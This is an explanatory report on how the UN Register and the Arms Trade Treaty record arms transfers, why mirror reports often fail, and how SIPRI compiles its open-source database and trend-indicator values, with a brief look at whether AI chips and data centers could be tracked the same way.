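# Independent arms transfer databases as a check on official declarations, and whether AI chips and data centers can be tracked the same way

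## Official arms declarations and the need for a third source

Arms transfers are deliveries of weapons from one state to another, whether as a sale, a gift or military aid. Governments publish part of what they know about this trade, mainly through two international reporting systems, the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (the UN Register) and the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), and through reports to their own parliaments. An official declaration is a government's own report of what it exported, imported or holds. Research bodies outside government compile separate records from open sources, meaning publicly available material such as company press releases and commercial satellite images. The best known of these bodies is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which maintains a database of transfers of major weapons.

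Researchers use such records to fill in arms transfers that governments never declared and to check the ones they did. Other groups have recently begun to count AI chips and AI data centers with similar methods. Whether their counts could be used to check a state's declaration about its chips depends a good deal on how well this works for arms. Arms researchers start from the official declarations and their faults.

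### What governments declare

The UN General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, and states began reporting in 1993 with data for 1992. Every year the Assembly asks each member state to report, by 31 May, the weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year. UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs the Register, lists seven categories:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
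- large-calibre artillery systems
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including armed rotary-wing drones
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

The Register covers weapons that the UN considered "indispensable to offensive operations", according to *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, a SIPRI paper (Wezeman 2019). The idea was that neighbours who could see a build-up early would have less cause to fear a hidden one. Exporters report how many units in each category they delivered to each recipient, and importers report how many they received from each supplier. Both count actual deliveries, not signed contracts. States may also report small arms, their military holdings and what they bought from their own industry.

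A state that traded nothing should send a "nil report", because otherwise nobody can tell whether it had no trades to report or didn't reply. But reporting is voluntary.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013 and which took effect in December 2014, requires the states that join it to report annually. The minimum data and the form are almost identical to the Register's, except that small arms are a compulsory eighth category. The treaty is looser in other respects. Under Article 13(3), reproduced in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025, Stimson Center), a party may report either "authorized or actual" transfers and may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. A party may also give financial values instead of numbers of weapons, and may restrict its report to the other parties.

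States can declare either authorized or actual transfers, and the two can differ because an authorization is a licence. A company may deliver fewer weapons than its licence allows, or deliver them in a later year. Of the 23 states that publicly reported imports of major weapons for 2024, Stohl and Bramlett found that 16 gave actual imports, three gave authorized imports, two mixed them and two did not specify. The United Kingdom was one of the two that mixed them, and its report does not show which entries are which.

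A state's ATT report does not provide an independent check on its Register report because the two contain such similar data. Wezeman compared them for 2017 and found only marginal differences where a state had filed both. The overlap is now partly deliberate, since a state can tick a box on its ATT form to have UNODA use the same report as the basis for a Register submission.

National export reports can include two kinds of information that ATT reports lack, according to Costa and Holtom (2026) in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, a brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). One concerns brokering, transit and transhipment, where a state lets weapons pass through its territory or lets its citizens arrange a deal between two other countries. Romania reports the origin, destination and type of weapon for such operations. The other concerns refusals.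 The Netherlands publishes the destination, recipient, end user, goods and reason for each licence it denied, while the United Kingdom gives totals for licences issued, refused and withdrawn, with reasons. A refusal is useful to anyone tracking diversion, the movement of controlled goods from a declared buyer to a forbidden one, because it shows who tried to buy. However, each report is still one government's account, and it largely describes licensing decisions rather than what later crossed the border.

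### Who reports

As of 23 August 2026, the Register's database held 68 reports on 2025 transfers and UNODA's website had four more, according to *Status of Reporting*, an ATT Secretariat presentation (Nijs, 2026). That is 72 of the 193 member states, or 37 per cent, though late reports may raise the number a little. UNODA's circular to governments, *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), lists 75 submissions during 2025 and 71 during 2024, most of them presumably about the previous year's transfers.

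Participation is therefore well below its peak of 124 states for 2001 but well above its low of 45 for 2016. The tick box on the ATT form probably explains part of the recovery. According to Nijs, 41 of the 70 parties that filed ATT reports for 2025 passed them on to UNODA, compared with 31 of 80 for 2021.

The totals do not show which states reported, which matters more for checking. Wezeman analysed the reports for 2017. By March 2019 only 48 states, a quarter of the UN's membership, had reported, and 36 of them were European. Only one of Africa's 54 states reported, and one of the Middle East's 15. Nine of the ten largest exporters in 2013–17 filed a report (all but Israel), but only three of the ten largest importers did. The nine exporters accounted for 86 per cent of the world's exports of major arms over those five years, and the three importers for 20 per cent of imports.

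UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, even though most states do not report to it, because a few countries sell nearly everything. For 2021–25 SIPRI identified 66 supplier states. The 25 largest made 98 per cent of exports, and the top five, the United States, France, Russia, Germany and China, made 70 per cent. If the big sellers report, most of the trade appears in the Register, but only on their word. Wezeman estimates that importers' reports cover substantially less than half of the trade.

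The treaty has a higher reporting rate, though only among its own members. It had 118 parties in August 2026. Of the 115 that owed a report for 2025, 70 had filed one, or 61 per cent. The rate for 2015, the first year, is now 87 per cent, but more than a decade of late filing has raised it. The United States and Russia, the two largest exporters of 2013–17, are not parties, nor are many of the largest importers.

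Parties also withhold a larger share of their reports from the public, up from 8 per cent for 2015 to 30 per cent for 2025. Costa and Holtom count 16 parties that have only ever sent restricted reports. China and Brazil restricted their reports for 2024, so outside researchers can learn only that the reports exist.

The ATT Monitor, a non-governmental project that reviews the reports each year, applies a stricter standard. It calls a report meaningfully transparent if it is public, separates weapons by type, names the trading partners, states whether the figures are authorizations or deliveries, and gives either units or values. Readers need roughly this information to compare one state's declaration with another's. At UNIDIR's *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a press conference, the project's researchers said that 26 parties had met all five conditions for 2024.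 That is 23 per cent of those required to report, the lowest share since the treaty took effect.

### Mirror reports and how they fail

Both the Register and the treaty call for reports of imports as well as exports, so every transfer between two reporting states should appear twice. The other party's report of the same transfer is called the mirror report. If one state declares that it sent 20 tanks and its customer declares that it received 20, each declaration is some evidence for the other.

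The check does sometimes work. For 2017, Australia reported importing missiles or launchers from the United States but entered the number as "Not declared", while the American report listed four.

Checking exporters' reports against importers' reports mostly does not work. Wezeman examined the 306 lines in the exporters' reports for 2017, where a line is a single entry, such as Poland's 23 tanks to Czechia. Half of them, 153, concerned importers that had sent no report. Other lines did not belong in the Register; the United Kingdom, for example, has for years filled most of its export report with museum pieces and collectors' items. Of the remaining 81 lines, which should have had a counterpart in an importer's report, 20 did.

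His definition of a match was generous, too. He accepted numbers that differed by up to 25 per cent, and he accepted similar totals in a category where one or both sides had not described the weapon. Counted in weapons, the result depends heavily on missiles:

| Category, 2017 | Units that exporters reported | Units that importers' reports matched |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 191 | 20 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,816 | 70 |
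| Large-calibre artillery | 1,242 | 28 |
| Combat aircraft | 179 | 23 |
| Attack helicopters | 154 | 0 |
| Warships | 19 | 0 |
| Missiles and launchers | 19,923 | 5,920 |
| Total | 24,524 | 6,061 |

Excluding missiles, importers' reports matched 141 of 4,601 weapons, about 3 per cent. Much of this is because importers did not report, so the figure mainly shows how rarely there is an importer's report to compare, and is a poor measure of how often governments disagree. An earlier count by SIPRI (2015), made while reports for 2014 were still coming in, avoids this problem by covering only transfers where both governments had filed reports. Of 50 such transfers, five matched exactly, six appeared in both reports with different numbers, and 39 appeared in only one.

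A mismatch between two governments' reports does not necessarily mean that either lied. Wezeman notes that they may read the categories differently, date the same delivery to different years, or disagree about whether a transfer took place. The United States does not report weapons that it leases or lends, since it still owns them, but the borrower often reports them as imports. Under the ATT, an exporter may also report licences while its customer reports deliveries. Anyone who finds a discrepancy has to rule out these explanations first, but the reports often lack the detail to do so. Model names would help, and in 2025 a UN group of governmental experts recommended that states include them.

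The most common failure is that only one side of a transfer reports it, and this affects the treaty as much as the Register. The ATT Monitor's researchers added up the public reports for 2024 and found about 500,000 major conventional arms exported but only about 30,000 imported. They attribute the gap to the many large importers that have not joined the treaty. Some states do report but omit import details needed to check exporters' declarations. The United Kingdom declared no arms imports to the ATT for 2015 to 2021, and Sweden classifies the origin of the major arms it imports. Some import reports also contradict exporters' declarations. Of the 33 states that exporters named as recipients in 2017 and that sent a report themselves, 15 declared that they had imported nothing.

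Cases in which both countries fail to report a transfer are rarer in the evidence, perhaps because they are harder to detect. The delivery of at least four T-72B3 tanks from Russia to Belarus was announced in mid-2017, and the tanks took part in an exercise a few months later. Both countries reported to the Register for that year, but neither listed the tanks. Wezeman suggests that such omissions may result from mistakes in compiling the reports or from an agreement between the two governments. Because the two reports were consistent with each other, the official record alone could not reveal the omission, let alone explain it. Even when mirror reports match, both may leave something out, because buyer and seller are partners in the same deal and will usually share any reason to hide part of it.

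### The third check

A third source is a record that neither the exporter nor the importer compiled, and anyone can compare both sides' reports with it. It can do three things that the official reports cannot.

When neither the exporter nor the importer files a declaration, only a third source can show the transfer. Israel, one of the ten largest exporters, had filed nothing for 2017 by March 2019, so any sale it made that year to a buyer that also hadn't filed was missing from the Register.

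A third source can contradict a government's report, as the public evidence about the Belarusian tanks does. Governments have most reason to object to this use. SIPRI's researchers have repeatedly found omissions in government reports by comparing them with public evidence.

Outside evidence can also confirm a report. Wezeman linked many of the 153 export lines that had no possible mirror to contracts or deliveries already known from other sources, which provided the confirmation that should have come from the importers' reports.

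Confirmation needs more care than the other two, because trackers also read official declarations. France declared more than 600 armoured combat vehicles exported to nine countries in 2017. Other sources had already disclosed many of the agreements, but the French report was the first to give the numbers. Outside evidence could confirm that many of the deals existed, but not how many vehicles France delivered. If a tracker then copies the French figure into its own record, the two will match, but the match won't be independent evidence that the figure is correct.

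Good evidence of a delivery that neither side declared casts serious doubt on both declarations. A declared delivery that is missing from the tracker is less serious, because it may only mean that nobody published anything about it. Wezeman notes that Register reports have sometimes been the first public information on a transfer, including some from China and Russia.

### AI chips and AI data centers

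An AI chip is a processor specialized for training AI models or running trained ones. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. An AI data center is one or more buildings that house these chips, often many thousands of them, along with their network, power and cooling equipment. Unlike a data center, which stays where it was built, chips can be shipped in a box and change hands several times.

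The categories in the UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty consist of weapons and include neither AI chips nor data centers. A state can therefore report fully under both without declaring any of its computing hardware, and a shipment of chips between countries produces no mirror report in either system. Independent trackers have begun to count chips, but unlike arms trackers, they have no government declarations under these two instruments to test.

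## How SIPRI builds its Arms Transfers Database from open sources

SIPRI began recording arms deals in 1968 and published its first register of them in 1969. By 1993 it held information on about 15,000 transfers, according to its book *Arms Watch* (1993), about the first year of the UN Register. The head of SIPRI's arms transfers project advised the government experts who wrote the UN Register's procedures in 1992, and SIPRI briefed them on how it collected its own data.

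The database covers 1950 to 2025, and anyone can search it for free. It lists 162 states and four armed groups as recipients of major arms in 2021–25, according to SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), the fact sheet accompanying the latest edition. A small team produces the database, and the fact sheet has five authors. SIPRI (2026) describes funding the database as a recurring challenge, even though it had more than 150,000 visits the year before.

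### What the researchers read

The team has no special access to information and requires only that a source be open. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* lists newspapers, periodicals, reference works, company press releases and annual reports, television broadcasts, blogs and discussion forums, defence white papers, budget documents, parliamentary records, governments' own reports on arms exports and imports, and the UN Register. Researchers most often use the specialist trade press (such as *Defense News* and *Jane's Defence Weekly*), newspapers, official publications and the UN Register. Paul Holtom, who then ran the arms transfers programme, told Maureen Quinn of the International Peace Institute in 2012 that they also use reports by non-governmental organisations and UN panels of experts.

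The variety of sources is useful because different documents tend to record a deal at different stages. A budget may show that a government intends to buy a weapon, and a press release may show that the company has signed a contract. A photograph of the weapon with its new owner shows that at least some of the order arrived.

### Which weapons and transfers count

SIPRI limits itself to major arms because public information is too poor to track everything else. It draws the line mostly by size, weight, calibre or range:

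| Class | What SIPRI counts |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aircraft and helicopters of at least 500 kg loaded weight; drones of at least 150 kg |
| Air defence systems | All land-based surface-to-air missile systems; larger anti-aircraft guns |
| Armoured vehicles | All vehicles with integral armour, unless it is very light |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, rocket launchers and mortars of 100 mm calibre or more |
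| Missiles | Guided missiles and torpedoes; guided shells; guided bombs of at least 50 kg; one-way attack drones |
| Ships | Most ships of 100 tonnes or more; smaller ones if they are heavily armed or fast |
| Naval weapons | Ship-based air defence missiles, larger guns and anti-submarine launchers |
| Sensors | Surveillance systems with a range of at least 25 km; most fire-control radars; sonars for hunting submarines and ships |
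| Engines | Engines for military aircraft, combat ships and armoured vehicles |
| Satellites | Reconnaissance satellites |
| Other | Armed turrets for armoured vehicles; air refuelling systems |

SIPRI counts a boat below 100 tonnes if its top speed in kilometres per hour multiplied by its full tonnage is at least 3,500, so a 50-tonne boat qualifies if it can reach 70 km/h. SIPRI lists an engine, turret, sensor or ship's gun separately only if the part comes from a different supplier than the vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries it. In 2025, for example, the United Kingdom delivered two Trent-700 engines to the United Arab Emirates for tanker aircraft from France, and SIPRI recorded the engines as a British transfer.

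SIPRI's researchers have to decide how to classify new kinds of weapon. *Global trends in arms transfers, 2019–23*, by Wezeman, Djokic and colleagues, discusses the Shahed-136, which Iran supplied to Russia in large numbers in 2023. It looks like a drone and, at 200 kg, is heavy enough to count as one. But it flies slowly to its target with a 40 kg warhead and doesn't come back, so SIPRI classifies it as a surface-to-surface missile.

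As a result, SIPRI's database covers a wider range of equipment than the UN Register. Fewer than half of the ships and helicopters that SIPRI recorded for 1992 fell within the Register's categories, which also excluded radars. SIPRI's database still excludes small arms, ammunition, trucks, lighter artillery and most support equipment, but it includes portable guided missiles.

Besides sales, gifts and military aid, SIPRI counts loans and leases of at least three months, which the United States leaves out of its reports to the Register. It also counts licensed production, in which a foreign supplier lets the recipient build the weapon. In 2025 Australia received two K-9 Thunder self-propelled guns that a South Korean company had licensed for production in Australia, and SIPRI recorded them as a transfer although the finished guns never crossed a border. The Register's rules treat them as domestic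 production, so the two governments need not report them. In practice the line between a transfer and domestic production is blurry, because some "licensed production" consists of unpacking, assembling and painting a kit.

Four conditions apply to every transfer:

- The weapon must pass from one state, rebel force or international organisation to another.
- It must be for armed forces, paramilitary forces (including some police), military intelligence, a rebel force or an international organisation.
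- It must have a military purpose. This excludes VIP aircraft that an air force operates for other branches of government, and SIPRI also leaves out weapons sent only for evaluation.
- The supplier must hand it over voluntarily. Captured weapons and weapons brought by defectors therefore don't count.

An earlier statement of SIPRI's rules, *Coverage*, treated illegal deliveries that lacked proper government authorization as voluntary transfers and included them. The current rules exclude them. SIPRI evidently still records supplies to rebel forces, which it lists under the name of each group. But because of the exclusion, the database is not designed to catch diversion, even when a diverted weapon is large enough to count.

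### From a report to an entry

SIPRI adds a deal to its transfer register, a downloadable list of individual deals, only when it has verified reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. Some of its other published figures include weapons that a state has chosen but not yet ordered. One example is its count of 466 F-35 combat aircraft awaiting delivery to 12 European states at the end of 2025. SIPRI counts only deliveries when it calculates the volume of arms exports and imports.

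Holtom told Quinn that the team very rarely publishes information that only one source supports. It looks for several independent sources, including one from the supplier's side and one from the recipient's where possible. SIPRI keeps information without enough support in its files, and Holtom said there was a lot of it.

This makes the published entries more trustworthy, but it can also leave out real deals that researchers had heard about and couldn't confirm. Algeria, for example, is often secretive about its arms imports, and there were several unverified reports of Algerian deals with Russia in 2021–25. SIPRI warns that its estimate of Algeria's imports may therefore be too low.

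Each entry names a supplier and a recipient and then has seven fields:

- the number of items ordered
- the weapon's designation, such as "F-15 Advanced Eagle"
- a description of the weapon
- the year of the order or licence
- the year or years of delivery
- the number delivered or produced
- comments, which may give the price, the intended use, whether the weapons are aid, or any side deals

SIPRI makes a separate entry for each type of weapon in each deal. For 1992, it listed M-113 and M-2 Bradley armoured vehicles from the United States to Saudi Arabia separately, while the American report to the UN Register had a single line for 192 armoured combat vehicles and didn't give their types. To match the two records, a reader first has to add up SIPRI's entries.

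Brackets around a date or number mark it as uncertain or as SIPRI's own estimate, but they don't show how uncertain it is. A bracketed 50 might be anything from a near-certain count to a rough guess. The register also doesn't cite its sources. SIPRI documents them internally, along with the calculations behind its estimates, but an outsider who doubts an entry has to repeat the search or ask SIPRI.

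When SIPRI's researchers can't identify a transfer's supplier or recipient with reasonable certainty, they enter that party as "unknown". In Sudan, for example, the Rapid Support Forces, which have been fighting a civil war against the army since 2023, received four pieces of artillery and at least one air defence system from unknown suppliers. The army received a combat aircraft from an unknown supplier and arms from at least five states that SIPRI could name. An entry with an unknown supplier is evidence that a transfer took place, but it can't show that any particular exporter left the transfer out of its report.

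Countries sometimes build weapons together, such as the Typhoon combat aircraft, a joint design of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. SIPRI credits these weapons to the country where final assembly took place. Its earlier rules also allowed the supplier to be listed as "multiple" when it wasn't yet clear which partner would deliver, but the current rules don't mention this option.

The supplier in the register is not necessarily the country that paid. In 2025 at least 25 states agreed to buy American weapons for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts these weapons as exports from the United States to Ukraine. This makes sense for tracking weapons, but anyone checking a donor government's aid statement against the database would find part of that aid listed under another country.

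### Conflicting reports and estimates

SIPRI's sources are often incomplete, and they often disagree about a transfer's dates, the number and type of weapons, or even the parties involved. SIPRI says that it relies on judgement and on "informed cautious estimates", and it does not automatically accept official figures. Aude Fleurant, then the director of SIPRI's work on arms and military expenditure, gave an example in a 2016 post for the Forum on the Arms Trade. The United States had begun to file its report to the UN Register for 2015, which listed 36 M-ATV armoured vehicles going to Saudi Arabia. Other sources suggested that many more had arrived in 2014 or 2015, and Fleurant could not say why they were missing from the report. In such cases, her team checks the official figure against other sources and fills gaps from secondary sources that it trusts. If it finds no reliable figure, it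 makes an estimate, marks it as one and revises it when better information appears.

Working out when weapons arrived is one of the hardest parts of building the database. Newspapers and companies often announce contracts, usually with the total number of weapons ordered, but fewer people report how many arrived each year. SIPRI's statistics count deliveries by year, so researchers have to divide the total between years themselves. SIPRI's published methods give no formula for this, only the principle that estimates should be conservative, so the estimates may well be too low.

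Two cases from 1992 show how SIPRI's delivery dates can be wrong or differ from official ones. Late that year the press widely reported the sale of 36 second-hand A-4 Skyhawk aircraft from the United States to Argentina, and SIPRI recorded them as delivered. Sources published in 1993 indicated that the aircraft would not arrive until that year. In the other case, Germany reported a submarine it had built for South Korea as a 1992 export, when the parties signed the papers. The submarine was still on sea trials under a German flag at the start of 1993, and SIPRI waited until the South Korean navy had commissioned it. Germany and SIPRI agreed on the facts but defined delivery differently, so they recorded the submarine in different years.

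SIPRI estimates components more indirectly. According to the 2007 edition of its *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, a yearbook appendix, researchers generally derive the number of turrets from the number of vehicles or ships that carry them, unless they can find an exact figure. The estimate can be wrong if the count of vehicles or ships is wrong, or if some of them did not receive the foreign part.

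Estimates can also become harder to make over time. SIPRI reports that secrecy around American arms exports to Ukraine increased notably in 2025, making reliable estimates difficult. Public information showed that American military aid fell that year, but the exact amounts are much less certain. This is a large gap because Ukraine was the world's largest arms importer in 2021–25 and the United States was its largest supplier.

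### One deal from start to finish

Germany's sale of used Marder-1A3 vehicles to Chile, one of the examples in *Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012), shows how these rules work together.

The Marder-1A3 is an infantry fighting vehicle, which carries soldiers into battle and supports them with its own gun. Its integral armour puts it in the armoured vehicle class. SIPRI includes second-hand equipment, and it would have included the vehicles even if Germany had given them away. Because one state voluntarily supplied them to another for military use, the deal qualified once SIPRI had reliable information about the order or the first deliveries.

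The entry lists Germany as the supplier, Chile as the recipient, 146 as the number ordered, "Marder-1A3" as the designation and infantry fighting vehicle as the description. Public reports put the price at €7.3 million, or €50,000 per vehicle. SIPRI can record a price in the comments field, but the price doesn't affect the volume of arms it calculates, which it measures in its own unit, the trend-indicator value.

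The number delivered in a given year is the weakest part of the record. The total of 146 vehicles came from public reports of the deal, but SIPRI's researchers estimated the seven delivered in 2011 themselves, and SIPRI puts such estimates in brackets. Only those seven counted towards Germany's arms exports for 2011. If the true number had been 20, Germany's total for that year would have been slightly too low, and the total for some other year probably too high by the same amount. Such errors partly cancel out over a longer period, as long as the size of the order is right.

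Seven was also only the figure as of December 2012. SIPRI has replaced its entire data set every year since then.

### Why figures from different editions don't mix

SIPRI published the current edition on 9 March 2026. It replaces all the arms transfer data SIPRI published before, including the figures for the 1950s. Users can write to SIPRI to report errors.

Old figures change partly because new evidence about old deals keeps appearing. A government may publish a report late, or a trade journal may reveal that a delivery slipped by a year. Researchers then correct the entry, however old it is.

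SIPRI also changes what it counts. In 2002 its *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* listed only six classes of weapon: aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery, radars, missiles and ships. SIPRI added turrets in 2006 and unpowered guided bombs and shells in 2007. It has also changed some thresholds, such as raising the minimum weight for drones from 20 kg to 150 kg. SIPRI applies such changes retroactively to the whole database so that each edition is internally consistent.

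This makes comparisons across editions misleading. Suppose a researcher takes a country's exports for 1997–2001 from the 2002 yearbook and its exports for 2003–2007 from the 2008 yearbook. The later figures include turrets and guided bombs, and the earlier ones don't. If the country made a lot of both, its exports would seem to have grown even if it shipped the same weapons in both periods. The 2008 edition of SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* warns readers not to combine or compare data from different editions.

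The differences affect even the headline rankings. SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2020* (2021) ranks Australia fourth among arms importers for 2016–20, but the March 2026 edition ranks it fifth for the same years. SIPRI now reports that Australia fell from fifth place to tenth between 2016–20 and 2021–25, using the 2026 data for both periods.

Anyone who uses the database should therefore take the figures for every year from a single edition and note its date. The edition also matters when checking a state's declaration against SIPRI's figure. A gap between the two may disappear in the next edition, either because SIPRI found new evidence or because it adopted the state's number.

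## How SIPRI measures the volume of arms transfers

SIPRI measures the volume of arms transfers using the trend-indicator value (TIV) rather than money. To rank suppliers or tell whether the trade is growing, researchers need a unit that fits different kinds of weapons. In 2025, for example, Qatar received six F-15 combat aircraft and Australia received two K-9 self-propelled guns, and counting these as eight weapons would be a poor measure of volume.

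### Why prices will not do

SIPRI set out its objections to using prices most fully in 2007. Many deals have no reliable published price. When a price is public, it nearly always covers the whole deal, which may include spare parts, ammunition, training, support vehicles and software changes as well as the weapons. The terms of payment, such as loans and discounts, often stay secret, so a published total may not be what the buyer paid.

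A measure based on payments would also undercount arms given as aid. Ukraine received most of its arms imports in 2021–25 this way, according to SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026), and such a measure would record little or nothing for most of them.

The financial value of arms orders can also be high when the volume of weapons ordered is low. Sam Perlo Freeman, an economist who worked at SIPRI until 2016, compared the financial value of the United Kingdom's export orders each year with the TIV of the weapons ordered and found virtually no correlation (*How Big Is the International Arms Trade?*, World Peace Foundation, 2018). In 2013, orders reached a peak of £9.8 billion but a low point in TIV, mainly because of a large new contract to service Saudi Arabia's Typhoon combat aircraft, which included no new aircraft.

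### From production cost to TIV

SIPRI does use prices at one point in its method. It starts with a core set of weapons whose unit production costs are public. According to Perlo Freeman, most of these weapons are American, because the United States publishes such costs, and SIPRI converts the costs into constant 1990 prices to remove the effect of inflation.

SIPRI assumes that a weapon's cost roughly reflects its worth as a military resource. In its example, a combat aircraft bought for $10 million is twice the resource of one bought for $5 million, and a $100 million submarine is ten times that of the $10 million aircraft.

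Most weapons have no published cost, so SIPRI's researchers value them by comparison with the core set:

1. They look for the core weapon whose description is closest, such as another combat aircraft.
2. They compare size and performance, meaning weight, speed, range and payload. They would compare a 15,000 kg combat aircraft with a core aircraft of similar size.
3. They compare other features, including electronics, engine, armament, materials, and whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks.
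4. They choose a core weapon from the same period, so that they don't rate an old design against a new one.

The result is a fixed value for one new weapon of that type. If the weapon has already served in another country's armed forces, SIPRI gives it 40 per cent of the new value. If the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified a used weapon before delivery, it gets 66 per cent. The volume of a delivery is then:

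**TIV = number delivered × value of one new weapon × condition factor**

SIPRI multiplies the number of weapons delivered by their unit trend-indicator value and by a condition factor, which is 1 for new weapons, 0.40 for used ones and 0.66 for refurbished ones. It then adds up the results by year, supplier and recipient. The H100-equivalent is a similar common unit for AI chips, although it compares them by a single measure of speed.

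### Three deliveries from 2021

SIPRI used deliveries from 2021 to illustrate the calculation in an earlier version of its methods:

| Delivery in 2021 | Number | Value of each (million TIV) | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Rafale combat aircraft, France to Qatar | 6 | 55 | 330 |
| Used Centauro armoured fire-support vehicles, Italy to Jordan | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| D-30 aircraft engines, Russia to China | 200 | 3 | 600 |

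The six Rafales were new, so they count in full, at 6 × 55 million, or 330 million. A new Centauro counts for 2.25 million, and a used one for 40 per cent of that, or 0.9 million. One new Rafale therefore counts for as much as about 61 used Centauros.

If Italy had significantly refurbished the 50 Centauros before transferring them, the condition factor would have raised their total value by 65 per cent, from 45 million to 74 million. SIPRI publishes no threshold for a significant refurbishment, so someone has to judge each case. It also acknowledges that used weapons of the same type may differ greatly in real military value, depending on their condition and what their owners have done to them over the years.

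China designed and built the aircraft that use the engines, the H-6K combat aircraft and the Y-20 transport, so only the engines count as transfers. Their total is larger than that of the Rafales and Centauros combined. The 600 million covers parts that Russia supplied and China needed to build its own aircraft, but a reader who saw only that figure might imagine a delivery of eleven Rafales. Supplies of parts and purchases of complete aircraft both matter to anyone studying China's dependence on foreign suppliers, but in different ways.

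A total made up of many small items also depends heavily on the count. If Russia had delivered 150 engines instead of 200, the total would fall by 150 million, nearly the value of three Rafales. An analyst who sees a large change in a country's TIV therefore has to check the register to see which weapons caused it.

When a supplier sells a complete aircraft with another country's engines, SIPRI subtracts the engines' value from the aircraft's and credits it to the country that made the engines. It has done this under its 2007 rules to avoid counting the engines twice. The two Trent-700 engines that the United Kingdom delivered in 2025 were worth 6 million each, so they added 12 million to British exports.

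SIPRI now illustrates its method with deliveries from 2025, and a new Rafale is still worth 55 million. France delivered four used Rafales to Croatia that year, valued at 22 million each, or 88 million in total. The six F-15s for Qatar were valued at 75 million each, or 450 million in total. Because each type keeps its value from year to year, a rise in the total reflects more weapons or more capable ones, not higher prices.

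### Weapons built under licence

SIPRI counts a weapon that the recipient builds under a foreign licence at its full value. Australia's two K-9 guns therefore added 2 × 4.5 million, or 9 million, to South Korea's exports.

Until 2006, the value SIPRI gave to arms produced under licence depended on the licensing country's share of the work. SIPRI dropped this method because that share was hard to establish and the margins of error were large, especially when the licensing country did most of the work. The present rule is simpler and easier to apply consistently, but it credits the licensing country with work done by the recipient.

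This can produce strange results, as SIPRI has pointed out. In 2013 the Russian military ordered 15 An-148 transport aircraft from a Russian manufacturer, which built them under a 2005 licence from the Ukrainian company Antonov. Ukraine banned arms exports to Russia the next year, and SIPRI has no reports of any major arms physically leaving Ukraine for Russia after 2014. Yet SIPRI ranked Russia as the second largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20 because of those 15 aircraft. The ranking is therefore not evidence that Ukraine broke its ban.

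### What the TIV can and cannot show

SIPRI recommends using the TIV to measure trends over time, each country's share of world exports or imports, and the share of a country's trade that goes to or comes from a particular partner. The main results of the March 2026 edition are all trends or shares of these kinds. The volume of transfers in 2021–25 was 9.2 per cent higher than in 2016–20 and the highest for any five-year period since the end of the cold war. American exports grew by 27 per cent and rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the world total. Russian exports fell by 64 per cent, and Russia's share fell from 21 to 6.8 per cent.

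SIPRI compares five-year periods because the volume can change a lot from one year to the next. A few large deliveries, such as the 450 million for Qatar's F-15s, can considerably change a smaller supplier's annual total without any lasting change in its trade.

A change in a country's exports is easy to confuse with a change in its share of the world total. Spain's exports rose by 6.7 per cent between the two periods, but its share fell from 2.4 to 2.3 per cent because the world total grew faster. The published figures for the United States are consistent with each other, since export growth of 27 per cent and world growth of 9.2 per cent would raise its share from 36 to about 42 per cent (36 × 1.27 / 1.092).

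Percentage changes can also mislead when a country starts from very little. Ukraine's imports rose by 11,896 per cent, which mostly reflects how little it imported before 2021. Its 9.7 per cent share of world imports is more informative.

Small differences between countries don't mean much either. Germany ranks fourth among exporters with 5.7 per cent and China fifth with 5.6 per cent. SIPRI publishes no error margins for these shares, and a modest change in the value of one weapon type or in an estimated number of deliveries could reverse the order. The gap between the United States, with 42 per cent, and France, with 9.8 per cent, is far too wide for such changes to reverse.

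SIPRI warns against comparing TIVs directly with gross domestic product (GDP), military spending, sales or the value of export licences. For example, dividing Ukraine's arms imports in TIV by its GDP would give a poor measure of the burden on its economy, because other states paid for most of the imports.

SIPRI's totals are easy to mistake for dollars because they are expressed in millions and the underlying costs are in 1990 prices. In the edition that Perlo Freeman used, the total for 2017 was 31,106 million TIV. Reading this as $31 billion would put the trade at about a third of Perlo Freeman's estimate of its yearly financial value in 2012–16.

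The TIV also does not measure military power. SIPRI gives an F-16 the same value whether the air force flying it is well or poorly trained. It also accepts the published costs of core weapons as genuine. However, a government may have paid extra to keep a manufacturer in business, or the cost may include research that benefits other programmes.

### Criticism of the valuations

The weakest part of the method is the step from a core weapon to one with no known cost. Perlo Freeman made several criticisms of it in 2018:

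- SIPRI published no complete list of the values it assigned.
- It did not disclose the criteria by which it compared weapons with the American core systems.
- A single member of the team decided the values.
- Nobody inside or outside SIPRI had conducted a peer review of them since the early 2000s.

The lack of a list was partly a problem of convenience, because outsiders could find most values in a spreadsheet version of the database if at least one weapon of the type had been delivered. But SIPRI's website did not link to the spreadsheet. Perlo Freeman attributed this to an old distrust at the institute of what the public might do with complex data.

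The second criticism needs qualifying, because SIPRI publishes the characteristics it compares, such as weight, range and electronics, and already did so in 2007. It doesn't publish how much each characteristic counts, or how it compares two aircraft when one flies farther and the other has better radar, so two careful researchers could follow the published steps and arrive at different values.

One of Perlo Freeman's examples shows how much depends on this judgement. SIPRI gave the Su-30MK, one of Russia's most advanced combat aircraft, the same value as the American F-35. He used the pair to explain the method and didn't object to it. But the F-35 is newer and stealthy, so another analyst could reasonably rate it higher.

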